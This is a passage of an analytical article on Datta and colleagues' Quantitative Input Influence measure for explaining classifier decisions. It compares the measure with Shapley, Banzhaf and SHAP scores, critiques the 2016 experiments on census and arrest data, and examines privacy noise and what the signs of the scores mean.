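For two features, the Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value. With more features, it gives more weight to medium-sized sets than the Shapley value does, because there are more of them. For the 13 features of the census classifier, sets of four to eight other features carry 85% of the weight in the Banzhaf index and 38% in the Shapley value. A feature's effect on its own carries 1/4,096 of the weight in the Banzhaf index and 1/13 in the Shapley value. Datta and colleagues consider the Banzhaf index more suitable if only large sets of features are likely to affect outcomes, and the Shapley value more suitable if small sets might.

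Banzhaf scores need not add up to the influence of the whole set. Suppose a classifier accepts people who meet three independent conditions, each of which half of the population meets. For someone who meets all three, randomising everything lowers the chance of acceptance from 1 to 1/8. The three Shapley scores of 7/24 add up to this drop of 7/8, but the three Banzhaf scores of 9/32 add up to only 27/32. However, the Banzhaf index satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two features are merged, the new feature's score is the sum of the two old ones. This could matter for the census data, which record education twice, as a category and as a number.

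The Deegan–Packel index applies only when *v*(*S*) is always 0 or 1. It is calculated by taking the minimal sets that can change the outcome, treating them as equally likely, and dividing the credit for each equally among its members. Datta and colleagues include it because it resembles a formal measure of responsibility. Under that measure, a voter in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would also have to switch sides to change the result. The 2016 paper derives the same 1/6 from the Deegan–Packel index, but it miscounts the sets that contain a given voter. The voters' index values always add up to 1, so 11 identical voters get 1/11 each.

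### The transparency schema

Datta and colleagues combine these options in what they call a transparency schema. To compute a QII score, an analyst must choose a quantity of interest, an intervention distribution that supplies the replacement values, a difference measure for comparing the quantity before and after, and an aggregation technique such as the Shapley value. The choices should depend on the question. To find which features matter most for group disparity, for example, the analyst would use disparity as the quantity and draw replacement values at random from the population. If only a few features can change at once, the analyst can average over small sets alone. The weights in the paper's formula for sets of up to *k* features add up to *k* + 1, so the analyst has to divide by that number to get an average.

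With a constant intervention, the Shapley value can also explain why person A was accepted and person B was not when the two differ in several features. Suppose A is old with a high income and B is young with a low income. Copying either B's age or B's income into A's record leads to refusal, so each feature has a unary score of 1. If both are copied one after the other, in either order, the first changes the decision and the second has no further effect. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley score of 0.5, and the total of 1 is the difference between the two decisions. If A's values are copied into B's record instead, neither age nor income alone changes the decision, so both unary scores are zero, but the Shapley scores are −0.5 each.

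A Shapley score based on random draws is the average of such comparisons. This follows from additivity, and Merrick and Taly (2019) proved it for a general class of methods in *The Explanation Game*. In the example of the young person with a high income, each row compares this person with one kind of person in the population, and all four kinds are equally common.

| Compared with | Age | Income |
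|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | −1 | 0 |
| Old, low income | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Young, high income | 0 | 0 |
| Young, low income | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.375 | 0.125 |

The positive score for income comes entirely from the comparison with old people on low incomes, whom the classifier also refuses. The first row, where income scores zero, is more useful to someone who wants to know why others were accepted.

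Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average score of about 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. Yet in over 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest score of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

They recommend choosing a comparison group that fits the question. In data from the lending company Lending Club, they examined a high-income borrower whom their model had rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00 to this risk. Compared with accepted applicants, credit score contributed 0.02, income 0.02 and the ratio of debt to income 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the main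 factor in both comparisons, contributing 0.10 in the first and 0.11 in the second.

### QII and SHAP

A year after QII, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also uses the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee describe QII as a broader framework because it covers more than individual predictions, and they count its Shapley scores among the methods that SHAP unifies. Their argument for the Shapley value also relies on Young's theorem. Two of their conditions, local accuracy and consistency, correspond to efficiency and monotonicity.

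SHAP starts with no known features and adds them one by one, whereas QII starts with the complete record and randomises features one by one. This makes no difference to the result, because each order in one procedure is the reverse of an order in the other.

How a method fills in the features it treats as unknown does matter. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options, which they call value functions. An interventional value function draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, as QII does. A conditional one draws them from people who share the known values. A single-reference one takes them from one fixed record, like QII's constant intervention. The first two agree only if the features are independent.

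Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. To make it computable, they allow assuming that features are independent, and note that one can then estimate SHAP values with QII's method. According to Sarpong and Commey, the widely used KernelSHAP algorithm is interventional by default, while TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees, has an interventional version and one that approximates the conditional version. A score labelled "SHAP" may therefore measure the same thing as QII or something different.

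Merrick and Taly show the difference with a variant of the moving company. Of its applicants, 50% are men who can lift the weight, 40% are men who cannot and 10% are women who cannot. One classifier hires all men, and another hires only men who can lift the weight. The table gives their scores for a man who can lift it and adds a last row calculated from the 2016 definition. IME, the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, treats all values of a feature as equally likely.

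| Method | Men only: gender | Men only: lifting | Men who can lift: gender | Men who can lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| IME | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| QII as Merrick and Taly describe it | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| QII by the 2016 definition | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The first classifier ignores lifting ability, but conditional SHAP gives lifting ability half the credit because everyone who can lift the weight is a man. An auditor could conclude that the company had partly selected for strength. QII gives lifting ability zero credit, as it does any feature the classifier never uses.

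The two QII rows differ because Merrick and Taly assume that QII draws each missing feature from a different person. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe it the same way in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. But in the 2016 paper, QII draws the features of a set jointly, and Sliwinski and colleagues, who include Zick, also take the replacement values from a single record. Under that definition, QII and KernelSHAP give the same scores for one person's positive outcome if they use the same classifier output and population.

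The second classifier treats gender and lifting ability alike, since it requires both. Gender still scores much lower because 90% of the applicants are men, and replacing a man's gender with a random draw seldom changes it. The symmetry axiom allows this because it concerns the effects of randomising the features, and those effects also depend on how common each feature's values are.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

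Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact. They compare the scores with a logical notion of relevance. A set of feature values is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a decision if its value belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

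Their main example has four yes-or-no features and can be restated as a lending rule. The lender asks whether applicants have ever been bankrupt and, for each of three banks, whether they have a loan there. It approves those with no bankruptcy and exactly one loan. An applicant with no bankruptcy and no loans is refused. Having no loans guarantees refusal, with or without a bankruptcy, so bankruptcy is irrelevant to this refusal and the three loan features are relevant. Changing any one of the loan answers would bring approval.

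Suppose all 16 combinations of answers are equally common. If the analyst has randomised none, one, two or all three of the loan features, the applicant's chance of approval is 0, 1/2, 1/2 or 3/8. Randomising bankruptcy as well halves this chance. Each of the four cases has a weight of 1/4 in the Shapley value, so bankruptcy scores

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(0+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3}{8}\right) \approx 0.172$$

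The lender approves 3 of the 16 combinations, so the four scores must add up to −3/16. The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute terms, at about 0.172. By symmetry, the three loan features share the remainder equally, at about −0.120 each.

This result carries over to QII. Marques-Silva and Huang fix some features and average the classifier's output over all values of the others, with equal weights. QII's randomised intervention does the same if all combinations of feature values are equally common, and the average of a 0-or-1 output is the probability of the positive class that QII uses. The unary scores, by contrast, agree with the logical analysis in this case, with 0 for bankruptcy and −0.5 for each loan feature.

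Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the use of Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The score of 0.172 is positive because a clean record helps applicants in general, and it helps explain how this applicant's prospects differ from the average. The earlier example of the young person with a high income shows a milder form of the same problem. Being young guarantees refusal, so income is irrelevant, but it scores 0.125. The size of the problem also depends on the population. If only 2% of applicants had been bankrupt, bankruptcy would score 0.007 and the loan features −0.125 each, even though the decision rule would be the same.

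The example shows that the scores can't be read as a ranking of what to change. An applicant who ignored their signs would start with bankruptcy, the one answer that could not reverse the refusal. Even paying attention to the signs is not always enough. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant rules for four yes-or-no features, with each rule covering 16 possible cases.

| Finding | Share of rules with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
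|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than zero | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

These counts also apply to QII if every combination of values is equally common. They do not measure how often the problem occurs with real classifiers, which are not a random selection of rules, or in real populations, where some combinations are far more common than others.

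A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), extended the argument to classifiers with more than two classes. One such classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the class is 1. Otherwise, the class is the position of the last input that equals 1, or 0 if there is none. When only the first input is 1, that input alone determines the class, but its score is the closest to zero, at about −0.04, compared with about −0.17 for the second input and −0.29 for the third.

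This second result does not hold for QII's usual quantities of interest. Huang and Marques-Silva average the class labels as if they were amounts, so class 3 counts three times as much as class 1, and renaming the classes would change the scores. QII would use the probability of class 1 as the quantity of interest. The first input would then score 0.5 and the other two zero, which agrees with the logical analysis. If the outputs really were amounts, such as predicted film ratings, QII would produce the same negative scores as Huang and Marques-Silva. Those scores would correctly divide the difference between this output, 1, and the average output, 1.5, and the second and third inputs do contribute to that difference.

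## What the 2016 experiments found

Datta and colleagues tested their measures on two applications they built themselves. One predicts whether a person has a high income, and the other whether a person has an arrest record. They suggest that a lender might use the first to help make credit decisions and that a police force might use the second to decide whom to visit. No lender or police force used either classifier.

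### Two datasets and four kinds of classifier

The income data come from the *adult* dataset, which Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page. The dataset has 48,842 records and 14 features, such as age, education, occupation, marital status and capital gains. Datta and colleagues used 13 of the features and about two thirds of the records. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls *adult* "arguably the most studied benchmark dataset" in machine learning.

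The $50,000 threshold between low and high incomes affects what a classifier can learn from these data. *Retiring Adult* (2021) calls the threshold idiosyncratic and notes that almost all the Black people and women in the dataset fall below it. A standard logistic regression classifies 85% of people correctly but 92.7% of women, since "low income" is nearly always the correct answer for them. When the researchers varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, several methods for making classifiers fairer changed in effectiveness. They did not compute QII, but there is no reason to expect its rankings to stay the same when the threshold changes.

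Datta and colleagues' *arrests* dataset comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLSY97 Data Overview* describes a sample of 8,984 people born between 1980 and 1984. Interviewers questioned them every year until 2011 and every two years after that. Datta and colleagues took six inputs from the survey: birth year, gender, race, census region, history of drug use and history of smoking. The classifier predicts a history of arrests, which is different from a history of crime.

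The survey deliberately includes extra Black and Hispanic respondents. Black respondents make up 26% of the full sample but 16% of the part that represents the whole population. QII draws its replacement values from the dataset, so this oversampling affects the measured influence of race. Datta and colleagues do not mention correcting for it.

Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, the same four they used in their timings. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values, and a decision tree applies a series of tests to the features. They also trained a kernel SVM and a combination of many trees, which they call gradient boosted trees, a random forest or a decision forest in different places. They do not report how accurate any of the classifiers were.

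### Removing gender from the inputs

The first experiment compares QII with measures of association. Datta and colleagues trained each classifier twice, once with gender as an input and once without. They computed the Average QII of gender, which is unsigned, and several measures of how closely gender and the classifier's decisions are associated. One of these, mutual information, is how much knowing someone's gender reduces the uncertainty about the decision. Each arrow in the table points from the value with gender as an input to the value without it.

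| Classifier and dataset | Average QII | Mutual information | Correlation | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, *adult* | 0.036 → 0 | 0.045 → 0.043 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.286 → 0.295 |
| Kernel SVM, *adult* | 0.044 → 0 | 0.046 → 0.044 | 0.220 → 0.218 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| Decision tree, *adult* | 0.023 → 0 | 0.043 → 0.042 | 0.213 → 0.215 | 0.302 → 0.377 |
| Decision forest, *adult* | 0.012 → 0 | 0.044 → 0.043 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.315 → 0.302 |
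| Logistic regression, *arrests* | 0.135 → 0 | 0.049 → 0.050 | 0.265 → 0.253 | 0.298 → 0.301 |
| Kernel SVM, *arrests* | 0.149 → 0 | 0.047 → 0.053 | 0.247 → 0.260 | 0.033 → 0.096 |
| Decision tree, *arrests* | 0.116 → 0 | 0.054 → 0.051 | 0.262 → 0.257 | 0.335 → 0.228 |
| Decision forest, *arrests* | 0.109 → 0 | 0.053 → 0.052 | 0.262 → 0.259 | 0.223 → 0.129 |

Removing gender changed the mutual information by at most 0.006 and the correlation by at most 0.013, sometimes increasing them. The Jaccard index, another measure of association, changed by at most 0.008. It was impossible to tell from these figures which classifiers had gender as an input. The disparity figures changed more, but four rose and four fell.

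The paper's text describes disparity as a ratio, but the caption calls it "Group Disparity", which would normally mean a difference. It must be a ratio, apparently the women's positive rate divided by the men's, so a lower figure means a wider relative gap. The 0.286 in the first row is too large to be a difference, because about two thirds of the people in *adult* are men, and with that mix a correlation of 0.218 allows the two rates to differ by at most 0.23.

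QII's definition guarantees a score of zero for any feature the classifier does not use, so the zeros in the QII column are not a finding. The table illustrates the difference between a classifier using a feature and its output being associated with that feature, but it does not test whether QII measures influence accurately. To test that, Datta and colleagues would have needed classifiers whose reliance on gender they knew in advance.

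The scores with gender included are more informative because they aren't fixed in advance. Gender correlates similarly with the decisions in both datasets, at about 0.22 in *adult* and 0.26 in *arrests*, but its Average QII is three to nine times as high in *arrests*. A likely reason is that the census records in *adult* contain other fields that reveal gender. One of them, relationship, has "husband" and "wife" among its values, so a classifier can learn the difference between men's and women's incomes without using the gender field much. The six inputs in *arrests* include no proxy for gender as explicit as this.

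These scores also understate gender's effect on the decisions, because a random draw changes the gender in a census record only 44% of the time, and in a youth survey record half of the time. If the analyst switched everyone's gender instead, the decision would change for roughly 3% to 10% of people in *adult* and 22% to 30% in *arrests*. These figures average the rates for men and women.

### Which features matter most

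Datta and colleagues then ranked all the features of a decision forest by Average QII. They also computed each feature's influence on group disparity, measured here as the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive classification. For the census data, the groups are men and women. The table lists the features from most to least influential on decisions.

| Feature (*adult*) | Rank by Average QII | Influence on disparity by gender |
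|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 1 | −0.09 |
| Occupation | 2 | −0.02 |
| Relationship | 3 | 0.09 |
| Capital gain | 4 | 0.00 |
| Education (category) | 5 | −0.02 |
| Education (number) | 6 | −0.02 |
| Age | 7 | −0.02 |
| Hours per week | 8 | −0.02 |
| Gender | 9 | −0.07 |
| Type of employer | 10 | 0.00 |
| Capital loss | 11 | 0.00 |
| Country | 12 | 0.00 |
| Race | 13 | 0.00 |

Marital status ranks first, but the ranking describes the classifier, not the causes of income. *Causal Humility* (2026), which uses the same dataset to show how methods of causal analysis can disagree, lists several possible influences on income that the data do not directly represent, including discrimination and inherited wealth. The classifier can use only the fields it has, and being married may be correlated with something else that raises income.

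Capital gain ranks fourth in influence on decisions in general but has almost no influence on the gap between men and women, while gender ranks ninth for decisions and third for the gap. This difference between the rankings is the practical reason to let the analyst choose the quantity of interest.

For *arrests*, drug history has the highest Average QII, followed by gender, smoking history, race, birth year and census region. Drug history also has the largest influence on the disparity by race (0.08), followed by smoking history (0.05). Race and gender each have an influence of −0.01, and birth year and census region each have 0.00.

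Datta and colleagues conclude that in both datasets a feature correlated with the protected attribute, rather than the attribute itself, has the most influence on disparity, and that QII can identify such proxies. The sizes of the scores support the first conclusion. Their signs are harder to use because the paper's discussion of them conflicts with its formula.

They also infer from the census chart that "a classifier that did not use these inputs would be fairer". This does not follow, whichever way one reads the signs. Randomising an input changes the data given to a finished classifier, whereas dropping it means training a new classifier, which can rely more heavily on the remaining inputs. In the gender-removal experiment, for example, the census decision forest had a disparity ratio of 0.302 without gender as an input, slightly worse than the 0.315 it had with gender.

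### Simulated discrimination by ZIP code

In another experiment, Datta and colleagues added discrimination to the classifiers. They gave each person in the data a random ZIP code and declared a fraction *f* of the ZIP codes discriminatory. Everyone from the protected group who lived in one of those ZIP codes automatically received the negative class. They then increased *f* from 0 to 1 and recomputed the Average QII of two features in each dataset.

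In *adult*, as *f* increased, the influence of gender rose almost linearly and the influence of marital status fell. Datta and colleagues explain the fall by the fact that marital status is pivotal for fewer people. A woman in a discriminatory area is refused whether or not she is married. In *arrests*, they tracked race and drug history in the same way.

Unlike the gender-removal table, this experiment has a known right answer that isn't zero. If the discriminatory rule simply overrides the classifier, the population consists of a fraction *f* of people under the rule and a fraction 1 − *f* who are not under it, and Average QII is the weighted mean of the two parts:

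$$\iota_{\text{avg}}(f) = (1-f)\,\iota_{\text{avg}}(0) + f\,\iota_{\text{avg}}(1)$$

This is linear in *f*, so a correct implementation should produce the result found for gender. That result is a useful check on the software and the sampling, but it is less informative about whether an auditor could uncover such a rule without already knowing about it, because Datta and colleagues chose which features to plot and left out ZIP code, which together with gender determines who is refused.

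The rule is hard to interpret when applied to *arrests*, where the positive class is a predicted arrest. Taken literally, giving the protected group the negative class would spare its members visits from the police. Average QII is unsigned and can rise whichever class the group is given, so it can't be used to determine which one Datta and colleagues intended.

### Mr X, Mr Y and Mr Z

For the personal transparency reports, Datta and colleagues chose three people whose classifications might seem surprising. The reports use signed Shapley scores for the positive outcome, computed on decision forests.

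Mr X is 23, was born in Vietnam and works in craft and repair. He left school in the 11th grade, has never married and lives with his parents. He reports a capital gain of $14,344. In the data, only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, but the classifier still puts him in the low-income class. Datta and colleagues imagine that he might suspect his ethnicity or country of origin influenced the result.

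His chart does not support this. Race and country are in the middle, away from the large scores at either end. Capital gain has the highest positive score, so it counts towards a high income. Marital status has the most negative score, followed by relationship and education, and Datta and colleagues name these three as the features that led to his classification. The chart is compatible with the 2.1% figure because that figure describes everyone with large gains, while he is one man whose other features count towards a low income.

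If a lender used this classifier, the chart would be legally relevant to Mr X because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate on the basis of marital status. The chart is much less useful as advice, since following it would mean getting married to obtain a loan.

Mr Y is 27 and has an even larger capital gain, $41,310. He comes from Mexico, is married, has only a preschool education and works 24 hours a week in farming or fishing. The classifier again predicts a low income. Capital gain again has the highest positive score, and occupation has the most negative. Datta and colleagues find it interesting that his low level of education is not very important to the prediction.

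The chart only partly supports that remark, because the two versions of education in the census data have very different scores. Education as a category is third from the positive end, but education as a number has the second most negative score, after occupation. Someone who looked only at the bar labeled "Education" would conclude that preschool had not hurt him.

Mr Z is from the *arrests* dataset. He is a Black man born in 1984 who lives in the West and has no history of drug use or smoking, but the classifier predicts that he has an arrest record. Here, positive scores count towards a prediction of arrest, and the highest are for race, birth year and gender, in that order. His drug and smoking histories are at the negative end of the chart and count against that prediction.

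Datta and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion from this case. They argue that because the score comes from an intervention, it shows that the classifier actively uses race and is not merely correlated with it. They concede that they had given it race as an input, but take the case as a warning about using machine learning as a black box. Their inference is sound for this classifier. The case also shows how much a group score can leave out, since race had an influence of only −0.01 on the disparity between racial groups in the same dataset.

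Three cases chosen for their interest cannot show how often such reports are informative. Datta and colleagues also do not say whether the predictions were correct. Mr X's chart would look the same whether the classifier was right or wrong in predicting that he earned less than $50,000.

### Protecting the people in the dataset

A QII score depends on the records from which the analyst draws replacement values, so publishing it could reveal something about the people in those records. To prevent this, Datta and colleagues add random noise that makes the scores differentially private. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

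$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big)$$

With a small ε, the published result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data, so it reveals little about that person. The amount of noise required depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record can alter the score. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε.

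Most QII scores need little noise because they average over many records. Average QII is computed over |*D*|² pairs of records, and one person appears in only 2|*D*| − 1 of them. Changing that person's record can therefore shift the result by at most about 2/|*D*|, which is 0.00006 for the census data. At ε = 1, the typical noise is about 1/200 of 0.012, the lowest score for gender in the experiments. Shapley scores have at most twice the sensitivity of the influences they combine.

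Group disparity is the exception. Each member of a group of 271 people accounts for 1/271 of the group's positive rate, however large the rest of the dataset is. The sensitivity here is 2 divided by the size of the smaller of the two groups compared. Datta and colleagues treated a score as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005, and calculated the probability of this at ε = 1, which they call the loss in utility. The last column of the table gives the probability calculated from their stated sensitivity.

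| Group, as labelled in *adult* | People | Published loss in utility | Loss implied by the stated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,771 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Black | 3,124 | practically 0 | 0.0004 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,039 | 0.00006 | 0.07 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 311 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Other | 271 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The published figures are too low for the stated sensitivity. For the smallest group, Laplace noise with an average size of 2/271 exceeds 0.005 about half of the time, not 13%. The conclusion that large groups lose almost nothing still holds, but a private disparity score would be nearly useless at this threshold for the two smallest groups. An outside check on discrimination could matter a great deal for these groups. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020), which Zick co-wrote, found the same pattern with other explanation methods,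 where privacy mechanisms add more noise to the explanations that minority groups receive.

Small groups can also be the most exposed, so leaving out the noise is not an easy solution. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), another of Zick's papers, studied explanations made up of similar cases from the training data. In hospital records, where young children were a small minority, these explanations revealed young children's records more often than other patients'. Ethnic minorities were slightly more exposed than white patients. QII does not publish individual records, so the danger is less direct.

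Datta and colleagues also argue that sampling adds privacy, since a calculation on a random fraction of the records reveals less about each of them. This requires the sample to be a small part of the dataset, but in their timing experiment they drew 37,000 samples, more than there are records in the census data they used. The noise at ε = 1 also protects only a single published score. Under the standard rule for combining releases, the guarantees for thirteen such scores can add up to ε = 13, which is very weak protection.

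The guarantee covers the people whose records supply the replacement values, but not the person a report is about. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attack by Luo and colleagues on commercial machine-learning services. The attacker submits made-up cases to learn how inputs relate to Shapley scores, then obtains someone else's report and reconstructs that person's private data from it. The person need not be in the training set, and the attack recovers the most important features most reliably. Toma and Kikuchi showed that the reconstruction can be perfect when the Shapley values are exact and the model is a linear regression. Anyone who saw Mr Z's chart and could query the classifier might therefore be able to infer his drug history.

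### What nobody tested

According to *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable*, QII "provided better explanations than standard associative measures". The experiments support this only in the sense that QII reflects whether a classifier uses an input. Datta and colleagues did not show the reports to applicants, police officers or regulators, or ask anyone what they understood from them. Later researchers have tested people's understanding of explanations. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw a feature-importance chart for "Emily", an applicant whom a model had refused a higher credit limit, then took a quiz on whether such charts contained enough information to answer questions about two other applicants.

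None of the experiments used a deployed system. In May 2016 the Carnegie Mellon team was still looking for industrial partners, and ten months later Datta wrote in Fortune's *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (2017) that they had so far evaluated QII only on systems they had trained themselves. A real lender's classifier might have hundreds of inputs, and its operator might not allow thousands of queries about altered applications.

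Datta and colleagues did not check whether a report would help anyone change a decision, although such guidance was one of their stated aims. They could have tested this with Mr Y. Occupation had the most negative score in his chart, and the census data contain 13 other occupations. They could have entered each one in his record, using 13 calls to the classifier, to see whether any change of job would have put him in the high-income class.

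## Whether the scores show the direction of an effect

Someone who learns that income mattered to a loan refusal will usually want to know whether a higher or lower income would have helped. They are asking about the direction of the effect, meaning whether raising a feature's value makes a given outcome more or less likely. Average QII gives no information about direction. The signed scores give some, but it is easy to infer too much from a plus or minus sign.

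### Unsigned scores

Suppose the classifier from the earlier example accepted only young people with high incomes, instead of only old people with high incomes. The table gives the influence of age on each person's outcome.

| Person | Unsigned, either rule | Signed, rule favours the old | Signed, rule favours the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Young, high income | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
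| Old, low income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young, low income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Age has an Average QII of 0.25 under both rules, although its effects are in opposite directions. The signed scores cancel out when averaged over everyone, so the analyst has to look at one age group to see the difference. The influence of age on old people's positive rate is 0.25 under the first rule and −0.25 under the second.

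Average QII doesn't show the direction of an effect for any classifier, because it counts changed decisions whichever way they change. Suppose one lender approves exactly the applicants that another refuses. Any change to a record reverses both lenders' decisions or neither, so every feature has the same Average QII for both.

Davila-Pena, García-Jurado and Casas-Méndez (2021), in *Assessment of the influence of features on a classification problem*, object that the measure Datta and colleagues proposed in 2015 takes only positive values, which "prevents us from knowing the direction of the influence". They trained a random forest on 1,000 records they had generated, with four yes-or-no features coded 1 and 0. The response copied the first feature in half of the records and the second feature in the other half, so the third and fourth had no effect. The 2015 measure, which counts changes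 of class, was 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for the four features. Davila-Pena and colleagues' own measure averages signed Shapley scores separately for each value of a feature. For the response 1, the first feature scored 0.247 when its value was 1 and −0.250 when it was 0, and the second scored 0.260 and −0.260.

The objection was made against the 2015 measure, but it applies equally to Average QII. Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible profiles, and each 2015 figure is the share of these profiles whose class changes when that feature flips. If all 16 profiles are equally common, a random draw flips a feature half of the time, so the Average QII scores are half as large, at 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. These scores don't show the direction of an effect either.

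The signed measure also came much closer to zero for the two irrelevant features, but this has little to do with signs. When the first two features disagree, the response is 1 about half of the time, so the class the forest predicts probably depends on chance variation in the sample. The 2015 measure counts every resulting change of class in full, while the signed measure uses the forest's estimated probabilities, which hardly change. An analyst can compute QII from probabilities too.

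Critics who address the 2016 paper by name focus on problems other than direction. Sliwinski and colleagues object to its made-up records and heavy computation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that using the Shapley value to measure feature importance has mathematical problems and does not fit what people want from an explanation.

Average QII can be defended on the grounds that the size of an effect and its direction are different questions. Datta and colleagues offer it as a measure of a feature's importance, and their transparency schema allows different measures for different questions. The 2015 paper excluded direction through its axiom that relabelling a feature's values must not affect the scores. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, the 2015 measure therefore ranks the features by the absolute size of their weights,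 so weights of 3 and −3 count the same.

That axiom suits features whose values have no order, such as occupation and country. Seven of the 13 features in the census data are like this. Because occupations have no order, one can ask about the direction of an effect only by naming the two occupations being compared. For age or income, one can ask whether a higher value makes a given classification more likely, but a ranking by Average QII doesn't show this. An oversight agency that knows only that gender ranks ninth cannot tell whether the classifier favours men or women.

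### What the sign of a personal score means

Datta and colleagues say that a high positive Shapley score in a personal transparency report means that the feature often increases the certainty that the outcome is 1, and that a negative score means that it increases the certainty that the outcome is 0. This is correct if "the feature" means the person's own value for it. For example, Mr X's positive score for capital gain means that his gain of $14,344 makes a prediction of high income more likely than randomly drawn gains would. A gain of $20,000 would not necessarily make that prediction even more likely.

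The difference matters most when the classifier gives middle values the best outcome. Suppose a housing scheme accepts only households with middle incomes, and that low, middle and high incomes are equally common. Income is the only feature, so its Shapley score equals its unary score. A household with a low income is rejected, which counts as 0, but would have a 1/3 chance of acceptance with a random income, so its score is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. A household with a high income also scores −1/3. The two households get identical reports, although one would need a higher income to be accepted and the other a lower one.

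Davila-Pena and colleagues found the same pattern in another simulation, in which every feature took the values 0, 1 and 2. The response equalled the first feature in a third of the records and the second feature in the rest. The table shows their scores for a response of 1 beside those for the housing scheme.

| Feature value | Housing scheme: income | Simulation: first feature | Simulation: second feature |
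|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.333 | −0.091 | −0.172 |
| Middle | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0.445 |
| Highest | −0.333 | −0.120 | −0.245 |

Even when a feature always works in the same direction, the sign of a score need not match it. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, give the formula for a model whose output is a weighted sum of independent features:

$$\varphi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

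Here *βᵢ* is the feature's weight, *xᵢ* the person's value and *μᵢ* the average value. The Shapley score has the same sign as the weight only if the person's value is above average. Suppose a lender's credit score falls by 0.5 points for every $1,000 of debt, and the average debt is $20,000. The Shapley score for debt is −0.5 × (12 − 20) = 4 for an applicant who owes $12,000, and −5 for one who owes $30,000. The first applicant's Shapley score is positive because the debt is below average, but borrowing more would still lower the credit score. A reader who knows that the model is a weighted sum can recover the weight by dividing the Shapley score by *xᵢ* − *μᵢ*, but can't recover it from the Shapley score alone.

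The sign of a score can also depend on which of the model's outputs the analyst chooses. Suppose a bank computes a total for each applicant, equal to 1 plus income plus savings, both measured as deviations from the average, and gives a loan to everyone whose total is at least zero. Income and savings are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the bank approves 67% of applicants. An applicant with average savings and an income 0.1 below the average has a total of 0.9 and gets the loan. Income's score is −0.1 for the total, but Kumar and Chandran's formula gives it a score of about +0.23 for the decision.

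Both scores are correct. This applicant's income is slightly below normal, so it lowers the total a little. But the applicant is already approved, and replacing their income with a random one could only lose them that approval. Kumar and Chandran prove that such disagreements arise around the average whenever a model of this type approves most applicants, and that they also occur between the total and an estimated probability. The 2016 charts use the yes-or-no decision, so they can show an income score above zero even when income lowers the applicant's underlying number.

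### Differences in sign convention

A score's sign also depends on the order of subtraction, and the 2016 paper is inconsistent about that order. Under its equation for group disparity, a negative score means that randomising the feature widens the gap. But Datta and colleagues interpret the signs the opposite way when they discuss their results. They note that most features in the census classifier have a negative influence and conclude that randomising them would reduce the gap. For the *arrests* data, they take drug history's positive score to mean that randomising it would increase the gap.

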